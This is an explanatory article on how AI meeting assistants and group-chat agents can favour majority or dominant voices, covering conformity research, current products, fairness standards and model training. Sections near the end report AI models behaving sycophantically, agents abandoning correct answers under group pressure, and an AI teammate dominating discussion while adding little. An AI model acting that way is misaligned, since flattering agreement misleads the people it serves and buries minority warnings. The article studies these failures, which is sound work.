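# Keeping AI assistants in group discussions from favouring the majority or the loudest voice

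## How groups lose minority views, and what AI assistants do in groups

AI assistants now take part in meetings, group chats and public consultations. Most run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to read and write language. Some take notes and keep time, some draft documents for the group, and a few, mostly in research, argue with its members. All of these jobs involve choosing whose words to pass on. An assistant can choose badly by favouring the majority's view or that of the member who is loudest, speaks most often or is most senior. It can also bring out a view that the group would otherwise have lost. Research on both possibilities builds on much older studies of how groups without AI lose minority views.

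Suppose five people at a clinic meet to set the date for switching to new booking software. Midway through, the receptionist says that the old software still sends reminders to patients on blood thinners, and that nobody has checked whether the new one will. No one responds, and the discussion returns to the price. The manager proposes the first of the month, and everyone agrees, including the receptionist. An hour later, an AI assistant emails a recap listing the decision, the price and four tasks. The group had already dropped the receptionist's warning, and the recap makes the loss permanent by leaving it out. Colleagues who missed the meeting will read that everyone agreed, which is true, but they won't learn that nobody has checked the reminders.

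### Three meanings of "minority"

The receptionist was the only person who held her view, she spoke once, and she ranked below the manager. People use the word "minority" for all three conditions, which are easy to confuse because they often occur together. An opinion minority consists of members who hold a view that few others in the group share. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only in this sense and sets race, gender and ethnicity aside. Members who speak little take up a small share of the talking time, while a dominant participant has well above an equal share of talk or influence (20% in a group of five) through volume, confidence or rank. Members with low status risk more by speaking, and belonging to a demographic minority often brings the same risk.

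Holding a minority opinion, belonging to an ethnic minority and staying quiet are different things. A finance director who alone opposes a purchase may still talk more than anyone else in the room. A member of an ethnic minority may agree with the group on every agenda item. Someone who says nothing for an hour may be content or afraid.

Anyone building an assistant has to distinguish between members who hold a minority view, members who speak little and members who rank low, because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. If a group of five leans four to one towards launching a product and the two quietest members both favour the launch, an assistant that draws them out makes speaking time more equal but leaves the lone opponent worse off, facing two more voices for the majority. Experiments can also mix these problems together. Lee and colleagues put three "seniors" and one "junior"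 in each group and gave the junior the dissenting view. Many workplaces look like that, but the design cannot separate the effect of being the only dissenter from the effect of ranking low.

### Going along with the group

Solomon Asch, a social psychologist, ran the best-known experiments on how people respond when everyone else in a group disagrees with them. As he described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), seven to nine male students sat together and looked at two cards. One card showed a single line, and the other showed three lines, one of which was the same length as the first. Each student in turn called out the match. All but one of them were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant's turn. People who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 participants gave the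 wrong answer on 36.8% of the rounds in which the majority was wrong, though about a quarter of them never went along with the majority's mistake.

The variations are more useful to a designer than the headline figure. A single opponent hardly changed anyone's answers. The error rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, and larger majorities added little. When one other person gave the correct answer, errors fell to about a quarter of the usual level. So most of the pressure came from unanimity, which a single ally could break. An assistant that gives the unpopular answer might serve as such an ally, but people might not count it as one.

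Asch recorded what people said aloud. In interviews afterwards, some participants told him they had concluded the group must be right, while others had known it was wrong and gone along anyway. Psychologists use the term compliance for publicly agreeing with a view one privately rejects. The French psychologist Serge Moscovici built a theory around this difference, in which a majority makes people compare themselves with the others and conform. Lee and colleagues summarise the resulting agreement as direct, immediate and temporary. A minority cannot exert that pressure, but if it holds its position consistently, it can make others re-examine the question, and some of them change what they privately believe.

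Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux tested the second half of the theory in 1969. They showed blue slides to groups of six in which two members, working for the experimenters, called the slides green. The other four said "green" on 8.4% of trials when the two did so every time, and on 1.25% when the two wavered. The effect is small compared with Asch's, but it suggests that a minority's influence depends on repeating its view, and the receptionist stated hers only once.

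Differences in rank also put pressure on people to agree, which a count of who holds each view doesn't measure. Lee and colleagues draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who saw compliance as a first response to power, in which people conform to avoid repercussions or earn rewards without being persuaded. This is a hard problem for any assistant that works from a transcript, because "fine by me" reads the same whether or not the speaker means it.

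A 2026 experiment moved Asch's situation into a group chat. Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University studied 360 Americans and published the results in June in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), each participant imagined having just joined a company, where three colleagues invited them into an informal chat. One colleague raised a topic, gave an opinion and asked for the participant's. The topics were guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in primary school, and each conversation ran for five rounds of free-form messages. The three colleagues were AI agents instructed to hold steadily to liberal or conservative positions. Participants knew this from the start. The language model GPT-5.2 then scored the position the participant expressed in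 each conversation, from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative).

People in the conservative chats averaged +0.21 and people in the liberal chats −0.56, a gap of 0.77 points on a four-point range. In a second experiment, the researchers asked participants for their ideology beforehand and took it into account. The gap was smaller, at half a point (+0.12 against −0.38). Prior ideology explained 22% of the differences between participants, and the leaning of the chat explained 4%.

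Four per cent is modest, and what people brought with them clearly mattered more. But these participants had nothing to lose, since no real colleague would remember what they wrote, so the effect could be at least this large among people who must keep working together. Participants could also have been playing the agreeable new recruit described in their instructions, and the averages cannot rule that out. The averages also measure what people wrote, which need not match what they privately believe, as Dolan (2026) points out in *People shift their political opinions to match the room*. For the design of assistants, the more troubling detail may be that three pieces of software, openly labelled as such, were enough to act as a majority. PsyPost has also reported on AI agents that answer almost perfectly alone but become highly susceptible to influence once a group disagrees with them.

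### Facts that only one person knows

Conformity explains why the receptionist agreed to the date, but not why nobody took up the warning, since nobody had disagreed with it. Garold Stasser and William Titus found a more likely cause in 1985, when they asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers split up that candidate's good points so that each member saw only a few, most groups chose someone worse, even though the members together still had all the information.

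In what psychologists call a hidden profile task, group members can see the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) used a version in which five people pick one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each city has ten facts, which score 1 if good, −1 if bad and 0 if neutral. On the full list, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. However, the researchers divided the facts so that Myloria looked best in each member's set, which means all five would choose Myloria if they voted only on what they had read.

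Groups tend to spend most of their time discussing what everyone already knew, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. This tendency is called the shared-information bias. Suppose each member of a five-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact that he or she knows. The chance that at least one of *n* people who know a fact mentions it is 1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ, which is about 83% for a fact that all five know and 30% for a fact that only one knows. This difference arises even if nobody is biased, timid or deferential. According to Alsobay and colleagues, the bias gets worse because people prefer to share facts that support their own first choice, some leave the work to others, and some dread speaking up.

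In the city task, all five favour Myloria at the outset, so there is no minority opinion. An assistant that looks for dissenters would find none and might report a healthy consensus. It would have to ask what each person knows rather than what they think. Saying a fact once may not be enough either, as the receptionist found. Alsobay and colleagues attribute failure in these tasks to groups not working the information into the decision. A recap that treats repetition as a sign of importance would build the same failure into the written record.

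Groupthink is the broadest and least precise of the four ideas. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) to describe groups whose wish to agree overrides their judgement of the alternatives. One of his cases was the Kennedy administration's decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then an adviser, had opposed the plan in private memos but kept largely silent in the decisive meetings, and he later regretted his silence. Lee and colleagues describe a general sequence in which members censor themselves, the group loses their perspectives, and the desire for consensus takes over. Janis argued from historical cases, most of them known failures, so the evidence for groupthink as a single syndrome is weaker than the experimental evidence for its parts. The term is useful for describing a meeting in which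 several of those parts occur together.

### The jobs an assistant can do

Alsobay and colleagues borrow a distinction between process and content interventions from the literature on human facilitators. A process intervention structures the discussion, for instance by keeping time or asking someone who has not spoken to contribute. A content intervention adds a judgement or a piece of information. The distinction helps classify what assistants do, although process interventions can also bias a discussion.

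Prompting people to speak is the simplest process job. It falls to what researchers call an AI facilitator, an assistant that manages a discussion by prompting, questioning or recapping and gives no opinion of its own. Such an assistant can still favour some members through whom it calls on and when. A junior member called on straight after the manager has announced a preference is in roughly the same position as the last student in Asch's experiment.

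An AI assistant can contribute content to a discussion by arguing, either as a devil's advocate, which opposes the view a group is settling on, or as an ordinary teammate with opinions. An AI teammate can become the dominant participant. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) recounts an experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, in which 33 small groups of students had about eighteen minutes to decide whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. In 16 of the groups, one of the three teammates was an AI with the persona of a peer. The AI talked more than anyone else in every team it joined and contributed the least new information, while its two human teammates became less responsive to each other.

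A summary determines what absent members will know about a discussion and what the group will remember, even though summarising seems more modest than arguing. Its form alone can also change opinions. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated online discussions with two kinds of AI summary. A percentage breakdown of who agreed and disagreed increased conformity to the majority view, beyond the effect of reading the comments. A narrative summary without these figures made polarised threads look balanced, and readers changed their opinions less.

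Drafting joint text has more serious consequences because the group will sign the result. The best-known research system is the Habermas Machine of Tessler and colleagues. Alsobay and colleagues describe it as producing consensus statements on social and political issues over several rounds. Whoever writes the first draft, human or machine, chooses the text that others must object to if they disagree. Ranking comments matters most when a consultation draws thousands of them and no official will read them all. If comments are ranked by how many people agree with them, a view held by 3% of respondents may never reach the first screen.

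### What current products do, and when they speak up

Facilitator, an AI agent for Microsoft Teams meetings that was on sale at the end of 2026, does a good deal without being asked. According to Microsoft, it posts the agenda in the meeting chat, asks participants to define goals if it finds no agenda, times the topics and alerts people when the meeting overruns. It also writes live notes, which participants can edit, listing the key decisions and open questions. In an older description, Microsoft said it also recaps decisions and open questions halfway through the meeting and before the end. Participants need to @mention Facilitator to have it answer questions or search the web, but it offers to draft a document when the conversation turns to writing one.

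Microsoft lists no Facilitator feature that concerns how evenly people speak. Facilitator tags an absent colleague in the chat after others have mentioned them several times, but it has no listed feature for someone who is present and silent. Only organisers and presenters can switch it on or off. Microsoft also gives two limitations relevant to quieter members. Facilitator does not use the meeting chat as source material, so a typed objection may never reach the notes. When several people share a meeting room without voice recognition, the notes attribute their words to the room.

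One planned feature comes closer to addressing the clinic's problem. Microsoft's *Facilitator proactively detects and resolves knowledge gaps in meetings* (2026) announces that the agent will detect questions and expressions of uncertainty, search the web and post an answer in the chat, for example when someone asks a factual question and nobody responds. Microsoft has postponed the rollout to February and March 2027. The receptionist's remark might prompt the agent to post what it finds online about the new software. That could help, but the group could still fix a date without discussing the reminders.

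OpenAI gave its assistant more freedom to speak and has since withdrawn the product. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) described shared conversations that up to twenty people could join by invitation link. ChatGPT followed the discussion and decided when to respond, and members could also call on it by name. The company suggested using it as "an impartial referee" to settle a friendly debate, a role that directly involves the content of the discussion. The pilot began in four countries in November 2025 and went worldwide within weeks. Since July 9, 2026, nobody can create or join a group chat, as OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* explains. Existing chats are read-only in the United Kingdom and still accept messages elsewhere for now.

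Google Meet's assistant mostly takes notes. Once a user turns on "Take notes for me", the Gemini model transcribes the call, writes a summary with action items, saves it as a document and emails it afterwards (Google, 2026). In August, Google extended the note-taking to in-person meetings, where someone starts it with a button (Google, 2026). A separate panel, Ask Gemini, lists takeaways and decisions or briefs a latecomer, but only on request (Google, 2026). Only the person who asks can see the replies (9to5Google, *Ask Gemini coming to Google Meet for Workspace customers*, 2025). This lets a nervous member check a point privately, but if a latecomer gets a reply saying that everyone agreed, a member who disagreed can't see it to correct it.

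Slack, the workplace messaging service, takes a similar approach. It presents its assistant, Slackbot, as a personal agent for each employee and says it can recap busy channels, long threads and missed audio calls (Slack, 2026). Slack says the answers include only material the user already has permission to see. Two members of one project can therefore get different accounts of the same dispute. Slack also offers daily digests of "important channel activities", a form of ranking in which the software determines what counts as important. Unprompted messages come mainly from another product line, Agentforce, whose agents can send users notifications with buttons such as "Approve" and "Decline".

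Research prototypes speak far more often than the assistants people now have at work. The LLM facilitator that Alsobay and colleagues tested posted a message every 90 seconds, and the dissenting assistant of Lee and colleagues stepped in every eight turns. Microsoft expects Facilitator to give unprompted answers less than once per meeting. Most of the experimental evidence on AI in groups therefore concerns assistants that talk much more than those in workplaces. Workplace assistants probably influence minority views mainly through the written recap.

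## Deciding what balance between majority and minority to aim for

The clinic's receptionist was one of five people in the discussion and spoke once in an hour. If the assistant divided the recap by headcount, it would give her warning a line at most. If it considered the possible harm and what nobody had checked, it might put her warning first. Both approaches are arguably fair, and somebody has to choose between them before the assistant writes anything.

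A designer can choose among four broad standards. The assistant can give every member an equal chance to speak, weight views by how many people hold them, guarantee each view a hearing however few people hold it, or weigh views by the argument and evidence behind them. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) express the choice as a formula in which the assistant looks for the action *a* that maximises Σ wᵢUᵢ(*a*), where Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user *i* and wᵢ is that user's weight. The formula does not determine the weights, so somebody has to set them. Yang and colleagues warn that without an explicit rule for resolving conflicts, models may favour assertive wording or the roles that appear most often.

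A group can also use different standards at different stages. Parliaments, for example, reserve speaking time for the opposition and then decide by majority vote. An assistant can affect who talks, what goes into the record and how the group decides, and a standard that suits one of these may work badly for another.

### An equal chance to speak

In the position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want every participant to have an equal opportunity to contribute and be heard, with no individual, bot or elite group dominating. They argue that open formats are far from equal. Town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers and non-native speakers, and online forums with unlimited commenting let a few voices crowd out the rest. Some deliberation platforms respond by limiting how often anyone can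 comment. The standard is also practical, because an assistant can apply it by counting turns, without judging anyone's opinion.

But an equal chance to speak does not produce an equal hearing. If each person in a group of five gets two minutes and four of them agree, the majority gets eight minutes and the dissenter two. Listeners also pay more attention to higher-status people, and *Minority influence, status, and the generation of novel ideas* (2016) links that attention to the number of unique ideas other members go on to produce. A manager and a receptionist could speak for the same length of time and affect the group very differently.

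Every other standard depends on equal opportunity to speak, because an assistant cannot count, protect or weigh a view that nobody has voiced. Equal opportunity is best treated as a minimum for the discussion. It does not cover how to write the recap or make the decision.

### Weight in proportion to numbers

The best-known formal defence of counting heads comes from the mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. May considered a group choosing between two options and asked which voting rules meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out as follows:

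- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity:** if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if someone switches to an option, the result never moves against that option, and a tie breaks in its favour.

May proved that majority rule meets all four and that no other rule does.

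The theorem helps a designer see which condition each alternative to majority rule breaks. Giving the manager two votes breaks anonymity. Keeping the old software unless two-thirds vote to replace it breaks neutrality, because the rule favours the old software. Requiring two-thirds for either option breaks positive responsiveness, because one changed vote may leave a deadlock in place. Any of these choices may be justified. Courts, for example, deliberately give up neutrality when they presume that a defendant is innocent.

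A majority vote doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to each person. Suppose the new software saves four members of staff one unit of trouble each but causes the receptionist five. The majority would vote to adopt it, leaving the group as a whole one unit worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, the rule that maximises total benefit gives each person a vote in proportion to their stake. Majority voting also allows the same four people to win every vote.

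Supporters of equal votes can reply that people exaggerate their stakes, and that whoever assigns the weights gains more power than any voter. These are good reasons to keep votes equal in the final decision, but weaker reasons to allocate space in a summary by headcount, since a summary can report both how many people object and what they stand to lose. Formal methods can also represent groups of opinion proportionally in a joint text. None of May's conditions restricts what people hear before they vote, so a group can guarantee its minorities a hearing and still decide by majority.

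### When a majority is good evidence

There is a second argument for majorities, which is that they tend to be right. The French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet set it out in 1785, in what is now known as the jury theorem. Suppose five people must answer a factual question with two possible answers, each is right 60% of the time, and they judge independently. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are right:

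10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

The group is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for any one member. A group of 25 is right about 85% of the time.

Now suppose everyone copies the first speaker. The vote is always unanimous, but the group is right only 60% of the time, because all five votes reflect one person's judgement. If only two of the other four copy, the first speaker's answer still has three votes and always wins, so accuracy is again 60%. With one copier it is about 65%. The number of people who agree therefore means little until we know how they came to agree. Enríquez and colleagues list "correlation neglect", the habit of treating connected sources as if they were independent, among the obstacles to good public debate. A recap reading "four out of five agreed" encourages this mistake.

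The theorem also requires people to be right more often than not. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. Competent people can be wrong more often than right, as in the city task of Alsobay and colleagues, where an initial vote would have picked the wrong city.

However, copying is not always harmful. If the first speaker is an expert who is right 80% of the time, a group that copies does better than five independent amateurs. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that having opinion leaders does not by itself show that votes lack the independence the theorem needs. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a basic tension between independence and competence. Discussion, for example, can make people better informed while making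 their votes more alike. An assistant could preserve some independence and some competence by collecting each person's answer before and after the discussion.

All of this assumes that a correct answer exists, which Dietrich and Spiekermann identify as the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems. The question of whether the new software sends reminders has a correct answer. If the group is discussing whether the clinic should open earlier or close later, there probably isn't one, and the case for favouring the majority has to rest on fairness.

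### A guaranteed hearing, whatever the numbers

The classic case for hearing a lone dissenter comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that all of humanity would be no more justified in silencing one person than that person would be in silencing humanity. His reasons mostly concern the harm to listeners. If the unpopular opinion is right, they lose the chance to correct a mistake, and if it is wrong, they lose a clearer grasp of why their own view is right. Mill thought that most often each side has part of the truth, so the majority needs the dissenter to supply the rest.

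Mill argued for more than equal treatment of minority opinions. He wrote that on the great open questions of politics, the minority opinion has the better claim "not merely to be tolerated, but to be encouraged and countenanced", because it represents interests that people are neglecting at the time. He feared "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth more than open conflict. A recap that leaves out an objection is a small example of such suppression.

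He also thought people had to hear opposing arguments from those who believed them, not just from their own teachers, who would present them along with refutations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a similar test. According to Fortune (2025), it instructs Claude to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" when asked to set out opposing views. This means stating a position so well that its supporters would accept the account as their own. At the clinic, "Some concerns were raised about timing" would fail this test.

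Researchers can test whether dissent improves the thinking of those who hear it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and a colleague presented people with the judgement that blue slides were green, attributed it to either a majority or a minority, and then asked for word associations with "blue" and "green". People who had heard the minority view produced more associations, and more unusual ones, than either people who had heard the majority view or a control group. After their first association, people who had heard the majority view gave more conventional answers than the control group. This matters for Mill's argument because the dissenters widened other people's thinking even though they were wrong.

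In a later study, *Focus versus flexibility*, Peterson and Nemeth (1996) found that minority influence encouraged people to look at an issue from several perspectives, while majority influence could help on a task that required them to concentrate on one dimension. In *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, Martin and Hewstone gave participants a problem with one of three solutions, then a second problem with a similar structure, and their results went against Nemeth's theory. Word-association tasks are also very different from a decision about booking software. The evidence supports making room for dissent while a group is exploring its options, but it gives less reason to reopen the argument once people are carrying out a plan.

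However, guaranteeing every view a place can make a summary too long to read, since a consultation with ten thousand responses may contain hundreds of distinct positions. One answer is to guarantee only one clear statement of each distinct argument in its best form, along with the number of people who made it. The guarantee would not extend to equal space or repeated mentions. This controls the length, but it does not deal with views that are false or offered in bad faith.

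### Weight by argument and evidence

For factual questions, weighting people by how reliable they are beats counting them equally, provided the group knows who is reliable. Suppose that one of the five people is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote is then right about 79% of the time, so following the expert would improve the group's accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Deferring instead to a confident colleague among the other four would reduce it by about 19 points.

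A fluent speaker can make a weak case sound strong, and a model judging the arguments may respond to the same cues as people do. *Factual Yet One-Sided (2026)*, which studies AI systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, tries to counter this with an added instruction. It tells the model that its sources may lean one way and that it should not accept a conclusion because a document is longer or uses stronger language. The model should weigh the strongest evidence on each side and, if the question is genuinely contested, reflect the disagreement. This instruction is sensible for a meeting assistant too, but a model that receives it can still be swayed by confident prose.

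A more cautious design lets the group decide who is right. The assistant lists what each side has offered, marks which claims someone has checked and asks who will check the others. At the clinic, it could write that nobody had confirmed whether the new software sends reminders to patients on blood thinners, and list the check as unassigned until somebody took it on. The receptionist's warning would then get the weight its evidence deserves, and the assistant would not have to judge whether she was right.

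Evidence cannot settle everything. For example, it can show how many patients would come at seven in the morning, but not whether their convenience justifies staff losing an hour of sleep.

### Scoring two proposals

For choices of this kind, an assistant can ask people to score how acceptable they find each proposal, then combine the scores. How it combines them determines how much protection a minority gets. For example, a group of five might score two proposals from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (ideal). Proposal A suits three people very well and two badly, while everyone finds proposal B tolerable.

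| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.49 | 0.60 |

A has the higher average and would also win a vote by three to two. B has the higher minimum, which is the worst-off person's score. B also has the higher geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, because multiplying scores penalises low ones heavily. Economists call the product itself Nash welfare, and for a group of fixed size it ranks proposals in the same order as the geometric mean.

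*Optimal Voting (2026)* measures welfare with power means, which have the form ((1/n) Σ xᵢᵖ)^(1/p) and include all three measures. Setting *p* to 1 gives the average, moving it towards 0 gives the geometric mean, and moving it towards minus infinity gives the minimum. In the example, B overtakes A once *p* falls below about 0.83, so a designer needs only a mild dislike of inequality to choose B.

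Each measure has a weakness. The average can be high even when a minority is treated badly. The minimum depends only on the worst-off person, so, as *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization (2026)* points out, it may not change when anyone else's outcome improves. A single zero also reduces both the minimum and the product to zero, which *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation (2026)* cites as a reason for using a sum instead. On either measure, a plan that four people score at 0.9 and one at 0 would lose to a plan that everyone scores at 0.1, so anyone who realises this can veto a proposal by calling it completely unacceptable.

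People also use scales differently, and the economist Kenneth Arrow held that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. If one of A's supporters marks harshly and halves both scores, A's average drops to 0.53 and B's to 0.54, which reverses their order. Using the geometric mean preserves the order in this case, because halving one person's scores lowers both results by the same factor.

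A designer who wants to protect minorities in this way has to collect more than votes or thumbs-up ratings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives (2026)* reports that a single either-or comparison from each person is not enough to determine which of two options a more egalitarian measure should prefer. How much protection to give may also depend on what is at stake. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion (2026)* models decision-makers whose dislike of unequal outcomes changes with the size of those outcomes. A team might reasonably use the average to choose a restaurant and the geometric mean to allocate night shifts.

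### False balance, abuse and organised campaigns

Giving minority views extra weight does harm when the question has a known answer. *The Table of Media Bias Elements (2026)* defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or clear evidence for one side. Its example is a commentator who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thinks it fine for others to go on questioning it. Journalists often do this with good intentions, to avoid bias and let audiences make up their own minds. Correcting the false claim may not undo the harm. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites 2020 research by Barrera and colleagues in which false claims swayed people even when a fact-check accompanied them.

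Mill saw part of the problem, since he made an exception for mathematics, where "all the argument is on one side", and expected the number of settled questions to grow as knowledge improved. He would still have objected to an assistant that refused to let anyone contest a settled answer, because he distinguished sharply between acting on a belief that has survived every challenge and forbidding the challenge. An assistant can respect that distinction by stating the answer plainly, recording that a member disputes it and giving the dispute no more space than its evidence warrants. The finding about fact-checks gives an assistant more reason to leave a disputed claim out of a public summary with thousands of readers than to stay silent about it in a meeting where everyone has already heard it.

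Many disagreements combine a factual question with a choice of values. In a dispute over whether an employer should require a vaccine, for example, people may disagree about whether it causes a particular illness, which is a question of evidence, and also about how to weigh liberty against risk. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* recommends that models explicitly identify the two kinds of claim, so that they can discuss conflicts of values without treating false statements as equal to true ones. An assistant that did this would not give a false medical claim equal weight, but would still fully consider the objection to requiring the vaccine.

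A guaranteed hearing should not oblige an assistant to pass on abuse, where the problem is how people express a view and sometimes the view itself. Mill thought invective did the most damage when the majority used it, because it deterred people from holding unpopular opinions or listening to them, while dissenters had to speak with moderation to be heard at all. Removing abuse will therefore often help minorities, as long as the same rule applies to both sides. If a resident opposes a homeless hostel because of traffic and also insults the people who would live there, the assistant can keep the point about traffic and remove the insults. It can leave out a comment that contains only insults, since there is no argument to preserve.

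Organised groups can also exploit a rule that favours small ones. A campaign could post the same message from a thousand accounts to look like a majority, or divide itself into twenty apparent minorities and claim a hearing for each. Enríquez and colleagues note that agencies already struggle to extract anything useful from masses of often duplicated comments. Guaranteeing a hearing to each argument rather than each account removes most of the reward for these tactics. The assistant states a repeated argument once but still reports the number of submissions separately, because members of a patients' group who copy a template letter may sincerely agree with all of it.

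OpenAI's rules on balance reflect some of these concerns. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the company's aim of "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". These two criteria screen out fringe opinions and poor evidence, which makes sense for a chatbot answering questions about public controversies. But in a meeting, an assistant that applied both literally could drop the receptionist's warning, which was neither widely held nor from a published source.

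### Matching the standard to the setting

At work, someone usually has the authority to decide, and AI companies design their models to respect that authority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to treat a business that deploys it much like a relatively trusted manager. Claude gives balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, but the business can switch this off, for example to provide debate practice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends a chain of command by arguing that the company would otherwise have to decide moral questions on a very broad scale. Yang and colleagues also test models on cases where a chief executive's instruction must override an engineer's, but they weight participants equally when the task is to find a meeting time.

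An assistant can keep other people's objections in the record even when a manager has the right to decide. The manager may need those objections more than anyone, since staff have reasons not to repeat them. For this reason, the table below treats who decides separately from whose views are heard. Its recommendations are judgements based on the arguments above, and no experiment has compared all four standards across these settings.

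| Setting | Standard for the discussion and record | Standard for the decision | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding, such as whether the software sends reminders | Strength of evidence, with a line for each unchecked objection | Strength of evidence; a majority vote only if people judged independently | Mistaking copied answers for confirmation, or giving a disproved claim equal space |
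| Value choice, such as opening hours | Equal chance to speak and a guaranteed hearing | Majority vote for small matters; geometric mean of people's scores when a loss would be serious | The same people losing every time, or one person using a zero as a veto |
| Work under a manager | Guaranteed hearing, preferably before the manager states a preference | The manager's authority | A record that turns silence into agreement |
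| Public consultation | Guaranteed hearing for each distinct argument, with numbers alongside | Elected or appointed officials decide, using evidence for factual claims | Organised duplicates, and treating the people who chose to respond as a sample of the public |

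## Finding out whether a model leans towards the majority or the loudest member

Even if a team writes a standard from the table above into the assistant's instructions, the recaps may still favour the manager, because the underlying model may already lean that way. The lean can come from how chat software lays out a conversation, how the model was trained, or how it uses other people's statements as evidence.

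### Five people in one "user"

Chat software sends a model a list of messages, each labelled with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person asking, and "assistant" for the model's own replies. The format usually has no role for a second person. In the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested, messages from several people had to go into a single "user" message, with each sender's name in front as ordinary text. The manager's date and the receptionist's warning would reach the model as two lines from one user, with only the names to show whose wishes are whose.

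Training rests on the same assumption. Developers first show the assistant many prompts, each with one good reply. People then compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to give each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*). It estimates the probability that people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ as σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Finally, developers train the assistant to write replies that score highly.

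A reward model that gives each response a single score hides disagreement between users. Suppose four of the clinic's staff prefer a short recap and the receptionist prefers one that keeps her warning. The reward model can match this 80% preference by scoring the short recap about 1.4 points higher. If developers trained an assistant only to maximise the score, it would write the short recap every time rather than four times in five. Most training conversations also have only one user, so models get little training in handling conflicts between several.

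Training for approval can also make a model agree too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) attributed it to training that rewards agreement and looked for it among AI agents debating multiple-choice questions. They counted the debates in which at least one agent started out right and at least one wrong. With three agents and no judge, 27% to 52% of these debates ended without every agent choosing the right answer, depending on the models and question set. Some of them ended in disagreement, so the figure overstates how often a correct agent gave in.

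Yao and colleagues also told agents to be more or less agreeable. Groups of highly agreeable agents did worst and groups that mixed agreeable and stubborn agents did best, which supports the idea that sycophancy is a cause. In a meeting, sycophancy may be hard to tell apart from deference to the majority, because the people in the majority are also the users the model has learned to please.

Third, a model can lean towards the majority even without a flaw in its training. It bases its reply on the text of the discussion, so if four people say that the first of the month is fine, it has four statements in favour. Counting each one as evidence is often reasonable, but the transcript looks the same when three of the four are just echoing the manager.

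### What MUSES-Bench tests

The weighted sum that Yang and colleagues use to describe an assistant with several users comes with limits on what the assistant may do. In full, the assistant looks for the action *a* that achieves

max Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(*a*; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to *a* ∈ F(C_shared, Π)

Cᵢ is the private information of user *i*, and pᵢ is that user's level of authority. F is the set of permitted actions, which depends on the information everyone shares and on a policy, Π. The policy can set whose request takes precedence and who may see what. Such a rule differs from a large weight because no benefit to other users can outweigh it. If only the HR director may see salaries, the assistant must refuse to show them to an engineer, however useful they would be to everyone else in the chat.

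Yang and colleagues turned this into a benchmark, MUSES-Bench, and ran 26 models through three scenarios with invented users. The benchmark fixes the weights and rules in advance, so it tests whether models follow a given policy, not whether they would choose a fair one.

| Scenario | What the model must do | Rule | Selected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Decide which of several conflicting requests to accept, then carry them out | Higher authority wins | Choice of requests: from 14.8 (Llama-3-8B) to 97.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) out of 100 |
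| Access control | Answer authorised users and refuse others, including impostors | A list of authorised people, whatever their rank | GPT-5.6 Sol: 99.9 for privacy, 60.4 for helping authorised users |
| Meeting coordination | Find a time that suits everyone who must attend | Equal weights | Best success rate: 80.1% (GLM-5.3) |

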